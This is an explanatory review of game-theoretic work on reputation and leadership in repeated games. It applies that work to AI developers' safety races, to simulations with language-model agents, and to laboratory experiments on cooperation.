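Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, gives an example with a firm and its customers. If the firm takes care over its product, it earns 2 when the customer buys the premium version and 0 when the customer buys the basic one. Carelessness saves the firm 1 in either case, so it earns 3 or 1. Suppose a customer buys the premium version only if she is at least 70% confident that the firm is taking care. In a single round, the firm is careless, the customer buys the basic version, and the firm earns 1. If the firm could publicly commit to taking care, it would earn 2. A player's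 Stackelberg action is the action it would most like to commit to.

If the game repeats and the firm is patient, its average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2. If customers also believe there is a 1% chance that the firm is a commitment type that always takes care, the low-payoff equilibria disappear when the firm is patient enough.

The proof needs only Bayes' rule. Let μ be the probability that customers give to the commitment type, and let p be the probability that they give to seeing care in this round. The commitment type always takes care, so when customers do see it, their belief rises from μ to μ/p. If they doubted the firm, p was below 0.7, and their belief has been multiplied by more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. After k such rounds it is more than 0.01/0.7ᵏ. A probability cannot exceed 1, so

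k ≤ ln 0.01 / ln 0.7 ≈ 12.9.

An ordinary firm that always takes care will therefore meet at most 12 customers who doubt it, however long it stays in business. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives a short proof that the limit is ln μ / ln π for a general threshold π. If customers start with a belief μ of 0.1%, a tenth as high, the limit rises only to 19. A firm may lose its customers' confidence at any time, not just at the start, but the total number of doubtful rounds cannot exceed the limit.

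In the worst case the firm earns 0 for the first 12 rounds and 2 a round after that. Its discounted average payoff is then 2δ¹², where δ is the discount factor. This is 1.77 at δ = 0.99 but only 0.56 at δ = 0.9, less than the 1 it could get by being careless from the start. So the guarantee is useful only to very patient firms. Firms also need to expect the relationship to go on. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that can end for good, in which a reputation may be worthless even to a patient player. In the example, customers might abandon the product during the first 12 rounds, while they still doubt the firm.

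The theorem guarantees the firm a payoff, but the firm can get this payoff without always taking care. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculate how often it must take care. Their result implies that a very patient firm in this example takes care at least 54% of the time. In some equilibria it takes care hardly more often than that, and in others it always does.

Customers don't have to come to think well of the firm's character either. Suppose an ordinary firm always takes care because customers would desert it for good after one lapse. Both types of firm then behave alike, so customers learn nothing about the firm's type from seeing it take care. They remain 99% sure that it is ordinary, but they buy the premium version every time. Wolitzky notes that a player who keeps taking the same action convinces opponents that it will do so again, but doesn't necessarily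 convince them that it is committed.

Most of this concerns the leader's reputation with outsiders. The assumption of one-time customers fits some buyers and perhaps recruits, but rivals meet repeatedly. The theorem also does not help in a prisoner's dilemma with one-time opponents, because they defect even when they know the leader will cooperate. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, make the same point about a leader that simply moves first in a single round.

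One proposal is that the follower should move first, after the leader has promised to return cooperation with some probability. With the standard payoffs, a promise of 40% is enough, because the follower then expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The leader expects 4.2 if it keeps the promise but could get 5 by breaking it, so it needs a deterrent, such as a loss of prestige worth more than 0.8. If the leader had promised always to return cooperation, it would earn 3, and the loss would have to be worth more than 2. An exploitative leader therefore needs less of a reputation to protect than a fair one.

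### How a reputation wears out

So far, everyone has seen exactly what the leader did. Now suppose customers can see whether the product works but not whether the firm took care. The product works 90% of the time if the firm takes care and 60% of the time if it does not.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that customers must eventually learn that an ordinary firm is ordinary. Suppose customers are 99.9% sure that such a firm is committed to taking care. Even if they expect an ordinary firm to be careless, one faulty product lowers their confidence only to 99.6%. The firm can therefore save 1 by cutting corners and lose almost nothing. But it will be tempted again next time, and its products will fail slightly more often than a committed firm's.

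If the firm cuts corners one time in ten, its products work 87% of the time instead of 90%. Customers can't detect this difference from a few purchases, but over about 950 rounds it will typically lower their belief that the firm is committed from 90% to 10%.

An ordinary firm cannot avoid this by never cutting corners. If customers expected that, they would blame every fault on bad luck, and their opinion of the firm would not change. A firm with only its reputation to protect would then have no reason to take care. This argument covers equilibria in which customers respond only to the firm's reputation, but Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson prove the result for all Nash equilibria. Their *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extends this work to reputations that the firm itself cannot observe, because it does not know what its customers have seen.

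A patient firm can still earn the high average payoff in Fudenberg and Levine's result, because the losses come late and count for little when valued from the start. They matter more to anyone who deals with the firm in its later years.

Once customers know the firm's type, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without uncertainty about types. In one such equilibrium, the firm is careless in every round and earns 1. In others, customers punish a run of faults by buying the basic version for a while, which gives the firm a reason to take care. With these numbers, a patient firm earns about 1.67 in the best of these equilibria. Cooperation can therefore continue after the reputation ends, but it then depends on repeated-game incentives, and nothing rules out the bad equilibrium any longer.

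The theorem applies only to reputations for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if rivals knew the leader was an ordinary firm. A reputation for conditional cooperation can last if conditional cooperation is in the leader's interest anyway, because an ordinary firm would act in the same way. The leader can keep its reputation most easily in this case, but cooperation also depends on it least. If rivals rely on the leader to act against its own interest year after year, and see its conduct only through noisy signals, they will eventually find out that it doesn't.

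Perfect monitoring is an important exception. If everyone would immediately see even a single lapse, the firm can't cut corners gradually, and its reputation can last forever. A leader that wants to remain credible may therefore gain from letting others inspect it, and an honest leader would gain most.

Reputations do seem to last in practice, and one explanation is that firms change. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, assumes that the leader's type is occasionally replaced at random, as it might be when a new chief executive or owner takes over. Customers therefore never finish learning about the firm, and it has to keep proving itself to them, including after each change of management. Wolitzky reports that if the chance of replacement is ρ in each round, the leader is guaranteed at least the payoff it would get by starting afresh with a reputation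 of ρμ. If ρ and μ are both 1%, ρμ is one in 10,000. In the example with perfect monitoring, this would raise the limit on doubtful rounds from 12 to 25, counted from any date.

Customers may also see only the leader's last few actions, as in a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky describes. They trust the leader a little more after each good round. Once its visible record is clean, the leader exploits them and then starts rebuilding its reputation, so reputations rise and collapse in endless cycles. A perfect recent record is therefore a warning sign in this model, though most people would probably find it reassuring.

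### Rivals who are as patient as the leader

Rival firms differ from one-time customers in that they also plan ahead, and this undermines much of the theory.

A customer who expects care buys the premium version because she has no later rounds to worry about, but a rival may expect the leader to cooperate next time and still hold back. Wolitzky gives the example of a rival that suspects the leader will cooperate only until the rival responds well, and punish it from then on. This suspicion may be odd, but the leader cannot disprove it by cooperating, because cooperating does not show what it would do if the rival behaved differently. Mailath adds that one-time opponents face the same uncertainty about the future but have no reason to care.

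To benefit from a reputation, the leader must be willing to wait until its rival is convinced. A more patient leader can wait longer, but a more patient rival is also harder to convince, because even a small chance of a large reward or punishment later may justify holding out today. Suppose the rival holds out whenever its confidence in the leader's next action is below δ. With a 1% prior, the formula allows 458 rounds of doubt at δ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at δ = 0.999. In both cases, the discounted value of full cooperation after a wait that long is about 1% of what it would be if cooperation started at once, so making both players more patient does not help.

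Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, proves that the folk theorem survives when the players are equally patient, even if both have a little private information, so almost anything can again be an equilibrium. The uninformed player can deliberately choose actions that make an ordinary leader lose a lot by imitating a committed one. In Chan's account, the leader may have to accept these losses for so long that building the reputation isn't worthwhile. He concludes that an earlier argument for the power of reputation works only if one player is infinitely more patient than the other.

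Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, list two exceptions from Chan's work, but these don't offer much to firms that want to cooperate. In one, the leader's committed action is also its best action in a single round whatever the rival does, which in the two-firm game is defection. In the other, the firms have strictly conflicting interests, meaning that the leader's ideal commitment gives it the highest payoff it could get and gives its rival the lowest payoff the rival can be forced to accept.

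For example, an incumbent may want to keep a competitor out of its market. The incumbent earns 2 if the competitor stays out, 1 if they share the market, and 0 if the incumbent fights. The competitor earns 0, 1 and −1 in those cases. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer prove that if the incumbent might be committed to fighting, and other odd types are unlikely enough, a patient incumbent earns close to 2 in every equilibrium. The competitor would resist the threat only if it expected a reward later, and an incumbent that expects to earn almost 2 can offer almost no reward.

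They contrast this with a game in which both players earn 1 if they both choose the right action and 0 otherwise. Although the players want the same thing, a reputation for choosing the right action does not guarantee that they will get it. Between equals, then, a reputation is more dependable for keeping a rival out than for getting it to cooperate. Even the favourable result requires that only one player's type be in doubt. If both might be committed to fighting, Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer conjecture that the players would begin with a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

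Noise can help here because, if each player sees the other's actions imperfectly, accidents will sometimes trigger the leader's rewards and punishments. The rival then gradually learns how the leader reacts as well as what it normally does. Mailath explains that this makes reputation effective again when the leader is much more patient than its rival and the rival thinks a wide enough range of commitment types possible. A rich incumbent facing competitors that are short of cash might qualify. But imperfect monitoring also eventually erodes the reputation, as it did with customers.

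These results weaken the case for relying on a leader's reputation among similar firms, but they do not show that such firms cannot cooperate. The folk theorem allows for both cooperation and its failure. If equally patient rivals keep cooperating with no foreseeable end, reciprocity is usually a simpler explanation than the leader's type.

### A leader who knows more than its followers

In all these models, followers are unsure what the leader wants. In other cases, they may be unsure whether the common effort is worthwhile, and think the leader knows. For example, a firm that has studied a new hazard closely may know better than its rivals how much a shared safeguard is worth.

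In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Benjamin Hermalin (1998) models a leader who has private information about the return to a team's effort. Suppose three firms share the benefits of safety research equally. Each unit of effort produces a benefit of θ, and x units cost the firm that makes them x²/2. A firm gets only a third of the benefit from its own effort, so if it knows θ, it chooses x = θ/3. When θ is 3 and every firm knows it, each makes 1 unit of effort and earns 2.5.

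Now suppose that only the leader knows θ. If the others believed whatever it said, it would exaggerate. By announcing that θ is 6, it would get each of them to make 2 units and would earn 4.5 while making only 1 unit itself. The others expect this, so they ignore the announcement.

The leader can convince the followers of θ's true value by working first, where they can see it. In equilibrium it puts in 2θ/3 units of effort, twice as much as it would if everyone knew θ. When θ is 3, it puts in 2 units. The followers infer θ from this and put in 1 unit each, and the leader earns 2. To persuade them that θ is 6, the leader would have to put in 4 units at a cost of 8. Its share of the benefits would also be 8, so it would earn nothing, and it therefore does not exaggerate.

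The three firms together earn 9, compared with 7.5 when everyone knows θ. Each would normally do too little because the benefits are shared, but the leader does more to convince the others. Only the followers gain, earning 3.5 each, while the leader earns 0.5 less than it would if everyone knew θ. It would therefore rather publish evidence that its rivals could check, although the group would then lose the extra effort.

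The followers need to know that the leader is well informed and roughly what its effort costs, but they don't need to trust its character. If the leader has another reason to make the effort, such as winning customers who like careful firms, the followers can infer less from what it does. A good reputation with outsiders could therefore make a leader's example less persuasive to its rivals.

But when next year's hazard differs from this year's, the followers again do not know θ and cannot infer it from last year's effort. The leader must then exert effort again, or someone else must supply the information. This seems a good description of commitments that need regular revision. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, by contrast, players can rely on one old example for generations.

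Hermalin (2007), in *Leading for the Long Term*, turns to repeated relationships, where a leader may be able to rely on words because lying now would cost it belief later. In the three-firm example, let θ be 3 or 6 with equal probability in each round, and let everyone learn the true value when the round ends. An honest leader whom the others believe averages 6.25 a round. If they catch it lying, they ignore it from then on and choose their effort according to the average value of θ. The leader's own average then falls to 5.75. Claiming that θ is 6 when it is 3 gains it 2 today and costs it 0.5 in every later round, so honesty pays if

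0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which requires a δ of at least 0.8.

A leader of this kind has to keep its reputation for honesty, because without it the followers no longer know when extra effort is worthwhile. They still cooperate to some extent, but they do too much when θ is low and too little when it is high. Another firm with the same information, or an independent body that all three believed, could take over.

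The table shows when cooperation requires a lasting reputation. The first column covers the horizon, monitoring, the followers' patience and the leader's private information.

| Condition | Is a lasting reputation necessary? |
|---|---|
| Both firms know the last round, and each knows that the other knows | Yes, until the closing rounds. Followers must think that the leader might be committed to reciprocity. |
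| The rivalry has no known end | No, if the firms are patient enough for conditional cooperation. |
| Everyone sees every action | No. A reputation can last, but the threat of punishment can do the same work. |
| Everyone sees actions imperfectly | No. A reputation for acting against its own interest wears out unless the leader's type can change or followers forget. |
| Followers deal with the leader only once | No, but it guarantees a very patient leader nearly the payoff it could get by committing itself. |
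| Followers are as patient as the leader | No, and with no known end a reputation usually guarantees nothing. |
| The leader has new private information and shows it by costly effort | No, but it must make the effort again each time the information changes. |
| The leader has new private information and only announces it | Yes. Followers must continue to believe that it is honest, unless they can check the information elsewhere. |

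## Simulations of AI races and of language-model agents

In the models so far, firms work out the best reply to their rivals. Evolutionary models assume less, namely that each firm follows a simple rule and that firms copy the rules that earn more. In the AI-race versions, no firm has a reputation or a special role, so these models show how well safe conduct lasts when only payoffs and reciprocity support it.

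### A race with a prize at the end

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to dominate an area of AI. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost of 1 and takes one step forward, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and takes 1.5 steps. The two developers divide a market worth 4 a round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe runs a fixed risk of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

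Developers can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe (playing tit-for-tat). The table shows one developer's average payoff per round, calculated from the model's formulas with a disaster risk of 55% and the assumption that nobody ever detects unsafe work.

| | Race of 100 steps | Race of 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers are safe | 51 | 1.01 |
| Unsafe against an always-safe rival | 68.6 | 1.09 |
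| Unsafe against a conditionally safe rival | 68.4 | 0.91 |
| Both developers are unsafe | 34.7 | 0.90 |

In the short race, the unsafe developer gains a half-step lead in the first round. Its rival then matches its speed but never catches up, so the unsafe developer takes the whole prize, and retaliation reduces its market income by only 0.2 a round. In the long race, the prize is spread over more rounds, so market income matters more, and a developer earns less by cheating a conditionally safe rival than by staying safe.

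Even the short race is long by the standards of the earlier models. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes a version in which another round follows with probability ω, so the average race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds. For an average of 100 rounds, ω is 0.99, far above the threshold of 1/2 in the two-firm game. Reciprocity fails because the rival has so little to withhold compared with the prize. If a breakthrough cut the race to five rounds, ω would fall to 0.8, but the prize per round would also rise from 100 to 2,000, which would harm reciprocity more than the fall in ω.

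When the prize dominates, the conditions for safe conduct are simple. Let p be the disaster risk and s the speed of an unsafe developer, and measure payoffs in units of the prize per step. Two safe developers earn 1/2 each and two unsafe ones (1 − p)s/2, so both do better safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

If only one is unsafe, it earns (1 − p)s and its rival earns nothing. Being safe is risk dominant if 1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

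p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would be better off if they all acted safely, but unsafe conduct spreads.

Han and colleagues confirm this by simulating a population of 100 developers. Each compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns by comparison, the more likely it is to copy it. A safe developer that earns 51 has an 85% chance of copying an unsafe one that earns 68.6. Adding the conditionally safe strategy does not change the outcome of the short race. When more than two developers race, the range in which unsafe conduct spreads widens, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win.

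In long races, safe conduct usually persists, and reciprocity and monitoring can partly replace each other. Conditional safety resists unsafe developers better than unconditional safety when outsiders rarely detect unsafe work, and worse when they detect it often. Long races can also produce too much caution if the risk is low enough that everyone would gain from moving faster.

People seem to reciprocate in short races anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a similar race with a maximum disaster risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe play did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% conditions, although Fernández Domingos and Han had expected less of it at 90%. But in an exploratory analysis of 338 participants,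 the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just made one. Participants who had fallen behind were also more likely to make unsafe choices. If developers behave similarly, a leader that falls behind because of its safeguards will be tempted to drop them, and if it does, its rivals will be more likely to drop theirs, whatever they think of its character.

### Promises backed by penalties

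In the short race, safe conduct survives without sanctions only if the risk of disaster is high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the race. Before it starts, two developers can agree to act safely, and the agreement binds only if both sign. This is a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise whose force depends on what rivals do. The rival or an outside institution can punish a developer that signs and then neglects safety, but not one that openly refuses to sign.

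Punishment slows a developer that breaks the agreement by one step a round. If its rival does the punishing, the rival also slows itself, by 0.3 steps in the milder case and by a full step in the harsher one. At moderate risk, from about 33% upwards, the strategy that does best is to sign the agreement, stay safe if the other side signs too, and punish violations. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to sign and instead race ahead, which in this model is also best for the group. When the risk is very high, they stay safe without signing.

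Developers that sign a commitment and then break it appear when punishing them lowers the punisher's payoff by a lot relative to the harm it does them. Han and colleagues attach a penalty to every commitment. Their payoffs suggest that without one, a developer that signed and cheated would earn exactly what an unsafe developer earns against a safe rival in the original race, so between the two thresholds the promise alone should not keep developers acting safely. In the simulations, any partner can impose the penalty, not only the developer that first proposed the promise, and an institution outside the race works about as well.

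### Reputation as a licence to organise

*Promoting cooperation by reputation-driven group formation* (Yang and Wang, 2018) gives reputation a more formal role in a simulation of 10,000 players on a grid, each with four neighbours. Every player tries to organise a group with its neighbours, but can do so only if it has cooperated in a large enough share of recent rounds. A player can therefore belong to up to five groups, its own and one organised by each neighbour. Cooperators pay 1 into each of their groups, and the group multiplies the money and shares it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Players copy neighbours who earn more.

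Cooperation was highest when the rule allowed no lapses. With a memory of five rounds and a threshold of 60%, which allows two lapses, cooperators eventually took over the whole grid at one setting of the multiplier. At the same setting with a threshold of 20%, clusters of cooperators stopped growing. A strict threshold also narrowed the range of multipliers at which cooperators and defectors could coexist, so the outcome changed more abruptly as the multiplier varied.

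A longer memory did not always help. With a threshold of 60%, two rounds of memory worked better than three, because a player who has defected once in three rounds has a score of 67% and can still organise a group. The strict rule works partly because the established cooperators are surrounded by players who have recently started to cooperate but whose records still bar them from organising. These newer cooperators benefit from the groups inside, while defectors further out get nothing from them.

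Yang and Wang use "reputation" to mean a record of conduct, and no agent in the simulation infers another's type from it. Each organiser has to keep its record clean, but no single organiser is indispensable, because its neighbours can still belong to up to four other groups if it loses its licence. The rule does have to last, and the simulation enforces it automatically and free of charge.

An organiser or leader may also have to reveal its move first in every round, which could let its rival exploit it. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, examine whether established equilibria of simultaneous play remain equilibria when one player moves first. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat do, because the rival could already predict the leader's move from the history. A leader that forgives at random is a harder case, because the rival now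 sees whether it has been forgiven before choosing its own move.

If two very patient firms have the standard payoffs, the leader can be just as forgiving when it moves first as when both firms move at the same time. Let q be the probability that the leader forgives a defection. A rival that sees the leader's move before choosing its own can always do the opposite of what the leader does. The leader then cooperates in 1/(2 − q) of all rounds, so the rival averages 5/(2 − q). This is no more than the 3 it gets from steady cooperation as long as q is at most 1/3. If the firms move at the same time, the rival can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns it (5 + 3q)/2 on average and gives the same limit on q.

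LaPorte and colleagues prove that six main classes of equilibria in which players look back only one round are stable in this way. They also give counterexamples in which players have longer memories or more than two actions. Since developers can choose among many levels of safeguards, the stability result may not apply to them.

### Language models as players

In newer simulations, language models choose the moves. Many of these simulations build on GovSim, which simulates shared resources such as fisheries. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models tested in GovSim sustained the resource. The others failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

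In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to GovSim. They ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in groups of 8 or 20 agents that fished for up to six cycles. Groups had no leader, a fixed leader, or a leader elected every cycle. Groups with elected leaders caught 55% more fish in total than groups with no leader and survived more than twice as long.

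Elected leaders also beat fixed ones by 17% on average, but the fixed leaders included some whom the researchers had prompted to be competitive. In the eight-agent GPT-4o runs with honest agents, groups under a competitive leader lasted 1.1 cycles. Groups with a fixed leader who cared about the others caught 221 units, compared with 179 under elected leaders and 118 with no leader. Elections seem to help mainly by removing bad leaders. What good leaders contributed is hard to tell, because they both proposed the group's policy and were the only ones to see accurate figures for each agent's catch. Another agent with the same figures might have done as well.

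*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) simulates a different game, about keeping a Mars colony alive. Groups survived less often the more their leader cared about others. Faulkner and colleagues mention as a possible explanation that selfish leaders were better at pressing others to contribute.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in each group of five, the manager, the power to punish and reward. The agents played a public goods game of 20 rounds, usually five times for each treatment. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a manager makes uncooperative models cooperate, but they compared groups that had a manager and could send messages with groups that had neither. The table separates the two changes and shows how often agents contributed anything at all in groups where every agent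 ran the same model.

| | No manager, no messages | No manager, messages | Manager and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.5% and 16% (two experiments) | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% in both experiments | 62% | 56–76% |

Messages account for nearly all of the improvement. In groups that mixed several models, cooperation was 99–100% with an elected manager. In separate runs without a manager, it was 99.5% when the group did not include Qwen and between 80% and 90% in the five mixtures that included it. Each of these figures comes from only two runs, and the results vary a lot. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another with the same rules.

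The experiment in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to removing a leader. It consisted of 108 ten-round games with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each group of ten contained zero, one or two simple programs that always contributed everything they had. Without these programs, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one program stopped the decline, and with two the share rose slightly. Letting agents see each other's individual contributions worked about as well as adding one program, which suggests that visible records can partly substitute for a leader.

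In an eleventh round, each agent faced nine strangers, with no programs and no record of past contributions. Agents from groups that had contained programs did not contribute significantly more than the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without adopting a norm. However, the test removed the old partners and the prospect of further rounds along with the leader, and conditional cooperators should also stop contributing when they meet strangers for a single round. The test therefore does not show whether the original groups would have kept contributing without the leader.

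None of these experiments removes the leader from a group that is already cooperating, or hides the leader's record halfway through, while keeping everything else the same. Such a test would be easy to add. After ten rounds, the experimenter could replace the leader in some groups and an ordinary member in others. The remaining agents would keep their memories and play on without knowing how many rounds were left.

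### How much the set-up decides

The strategies that modellers include can decide the result. To explain their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report that the resulting model, at its main settings, predicts 98% unsafe play when the risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People behaved almost identically at both risk levels. The model comes close to the human data only when its players are barely influenced by earnings and often switch strategies at random. None of the race models includes a strategy such as "stay safe as long as the first mover does", so a leader could not matter in them even if it mattered in reality.

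Language models choose their own moves, but their choices vary widely from model to model. Pham and colleagues had seven of them play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. The rival's previous move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead. Whether simulated firms appear to reciprocate could therefore depend on which model the researcher picked.

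Some models may not follow the game at all. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, they presented the game through several different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story affected play when P meant safe, but not when Q did, although the game was the same.

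Language models are also trained on many texts about prisoner's dilemmas, overfished lakes and inspiring leaders. Agents that rally behind a generous leader may be repeating a pattern from those texts, and they might do so even where real firms with money at stake would not. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that removing one component of a simulation shows whether it supports a norm, but not why agents change their behaviour. If cooperation collapsed after a leader left, the cause could be the loss of the leader's reputation or the loss of its instructions. To tell which, researchers would still need to measure what the agents expected of one another before and after the leader left.

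## Laboratory experiments that remove reputation from repeated games

In Kreps and colleagues' model of a repeated game with a known last round, cooperation collapses if it is revealed that neither player is committed to tit-for-tat. Experimenters can test this because they control what players learn about each other.

Andreoni and Miller's results broadly fit the model. People cooperated more in ten-round games than in single rounds, and more in early rounds than in late ones. But they might have done so without trying to pass for tit-for-tat players. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) ran a more direct test in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* by showing players what their partners had done in earlier games.

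### Exposing a player's record

The participants were 264 students at Ohio State University, who played ten-round games for money. In each round, the first mover chose whether to cooperate, and the second mover stated in advance how she would respond to either choice. Each player earned 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator earned nothing.

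Participants played five games, each against a different partner. They learned only afterwards that they would play five more with new partners, who might see their records. Because they did not know this during the first five games, they could not have played those games to build a good record. In one treatment, both players saw each other's record. In the control, second movers saw first movers' records, but first movers did not see second movers' records.

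The table shows how often first movers cooperated and how often second movers were willing to return cooperation.

| | First movers, games 1–5 | First movers, games 6–10 | Second movers, games 1–5 | Second movers, games 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mover's record stays hidden | 43.2% | 53.4% | 56.4% | 67.5% |
| Second mover's record comes out | 42.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% | 73.1% |

Cooperation rose in both treatments, so exposure can account for only part of the increase. The remaining gaps, 7.5 points for first movers and 5.6 for second movers, are weakly significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.063 and 0.071) and not significant in two-sided tests. It is safer to conclude that exposure did not reduce cooperation than that exposure raised it, but even the safer conclusion is a problem for the model.

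The clearest test came from second movers whose records showed that they had cooperated until late in a game and then defected, as an ordinary player imitating tit-for-tat would. Once exposed, they should have defected throughout, but none of the 12 became a habitual defector. First movers also grew more trusting when they could see records. Among those who had usually opened with defection, 19 of 26 switched to usually opening with cooperation, compared with 10 of 31 in the control.

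A very bad record did shorten cooperation, though, among first movers who tended to trust. When they met a partner who had habitually defected, they planned on average to defect after about three rounds if they could see the record and after about six if they could not. Warier first movers cooperated slightly longer with such partners when they could see the record, perhaps because they had expected even worse.

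The design removes the chance to pretend, but it also makes reputations clearer in one sense, because players have more information about their partner's type than they would otherwise have. Some types still remain in doubt. Many second movers looked cooperative partly because their partners had defected first, so nobody found out what they would have done near the end. The results suggest that it does little harm if rivals discover that a leader is self-interested, provided its record also shows that it usually cooperates.

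Cox and colleagues explain their results with simpler reasoning than the model assumes. Each player guesses how long her partner will keep playing tit-for-tat, without asking whether that would be sensible for the partner, and tries to stop first. Suppose a first mover thinks her partner is equally likely to start defecting in any of the ten rounds or never. If he has cooperated for nine rounds, only two possibilities are left, so the chance that he cooperates in the tenth is 1/2. Cooperating would earn her 7 × 1/2, or 3.5, on average and defecting earns 4, so she defects. In the ninth round three possibilities are left, and he cooperates in two of them. Cooperating would then earn her 7 × 2/3, or about 4.67, on average, which is more than 4, so she cooperates.

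A record of eight cooperative rounds followed by defection shows that the partner is an ordinary player. Someone reasoning in this simpler way would still find the record encouraging, because it suggests the partner will cooperate for eight rounds.

Other experiments initially gave the reputation model more support. Camerer and Weigelt, whose work Cox and colleagues review, found that behaviour in a similar lending game matched the model well if lenders believed that 17% of self-interested partners would cooperate anyway. But when Neral and Ochs changed the payoffs, players responded in the opposite direction to the model's prediction.

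### Cooperating only while there is a next round

People who cooperate and then stop near the end may have been cooperating for future gain, or they may be willing to return cooperation in the last round but expect their partner to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these explanations by asking each person to choose what to do if the round was the last and what to do if it was not.

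The experiment had 180 participants at Tilburg University. Each round had a 60% chance of leading to another. In the main treatment, players said what they would do if the current round turned out to be the last and if it did not. Second movers gave both answers for each possible choice by the first mover, so they made four decisions a round. In two control treatments, players learned before each round whether it was the last, and they behaved much the same way.

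| Second mover's plan | Share of plans | Share of second movers' cooperative acts |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% | 0% |
| Return cooperation, except in the last round | 33% | 57% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% | 14% |
| Always cooperate | 5% | 17% |
| Other plans | 13% | 12% |

Most cooperation was therefore strategic, although these figures come from only 30 second movers. First movers largely anticipated this. The overall cooperation rate was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in earlier ones, and more than half of that drop came from first movers who expected their partners to defect.

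Reuben and Suetens call the second plan in the table "reputation building", but it would also suit a player who feared retaliation in the next round, whatever her partner believed about her type. They tried to rule out this explanation by choosing payoffs of 33, 22, 15 and 10, for which grim trigger needs a δ of at least 11/18 (about 0.61). Because δ was 0.6, two players known to be selfish could not have sustained cooperation. But participants are unlikely to have noticed such a small difference. Reuben and Suetens calculate that the plan is profitable if just 2.8% of first movers would reciprocate even in the last round. The experiment is better evidence that people cooperate because of future rounds than that they cooperate to protect a reputation.

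That is consistent with the Ohio State results. If a partner cooperates because another round is coming, learning her reason does not necessarily change what a player expects her to do next.

### Patience, risk and experience

If people cooperate for future gain, they should cooperate more when δ is higher. Early experiments found only a weak effect, probably because each participant played a single repeated game. In the newer experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, people played many games and changed partners between them, so they could not carry a personal record from one game to the next.

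Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how the chance of opening with cooperation depends on δ and the payoffs. The table applies their estimates to the payoffs that Roth and Murnighan used in an experiment published in 1978.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and hardly respond to δ. With experience, they learn to defect when the game is likely to be short and to cooperate when it is likely to be long.

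The estimates also allow a comparison of the two thresholds from the two-firm game. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, about 43% of players in their fifteenth game would open with cooperation at δ = 1/2, where it first becomes an equilibrium. The share would be 51% at δ = 3/5, where cooperation becomes risk dominant, and 75% at δ = 0.9. Players evidently also care about the sucker's payoff, which the usual equilibrium threshold leaves out. If that payoff fell from 0 to −1, the share cooperating at δ = 3/5 would drop from 51% to 44%.

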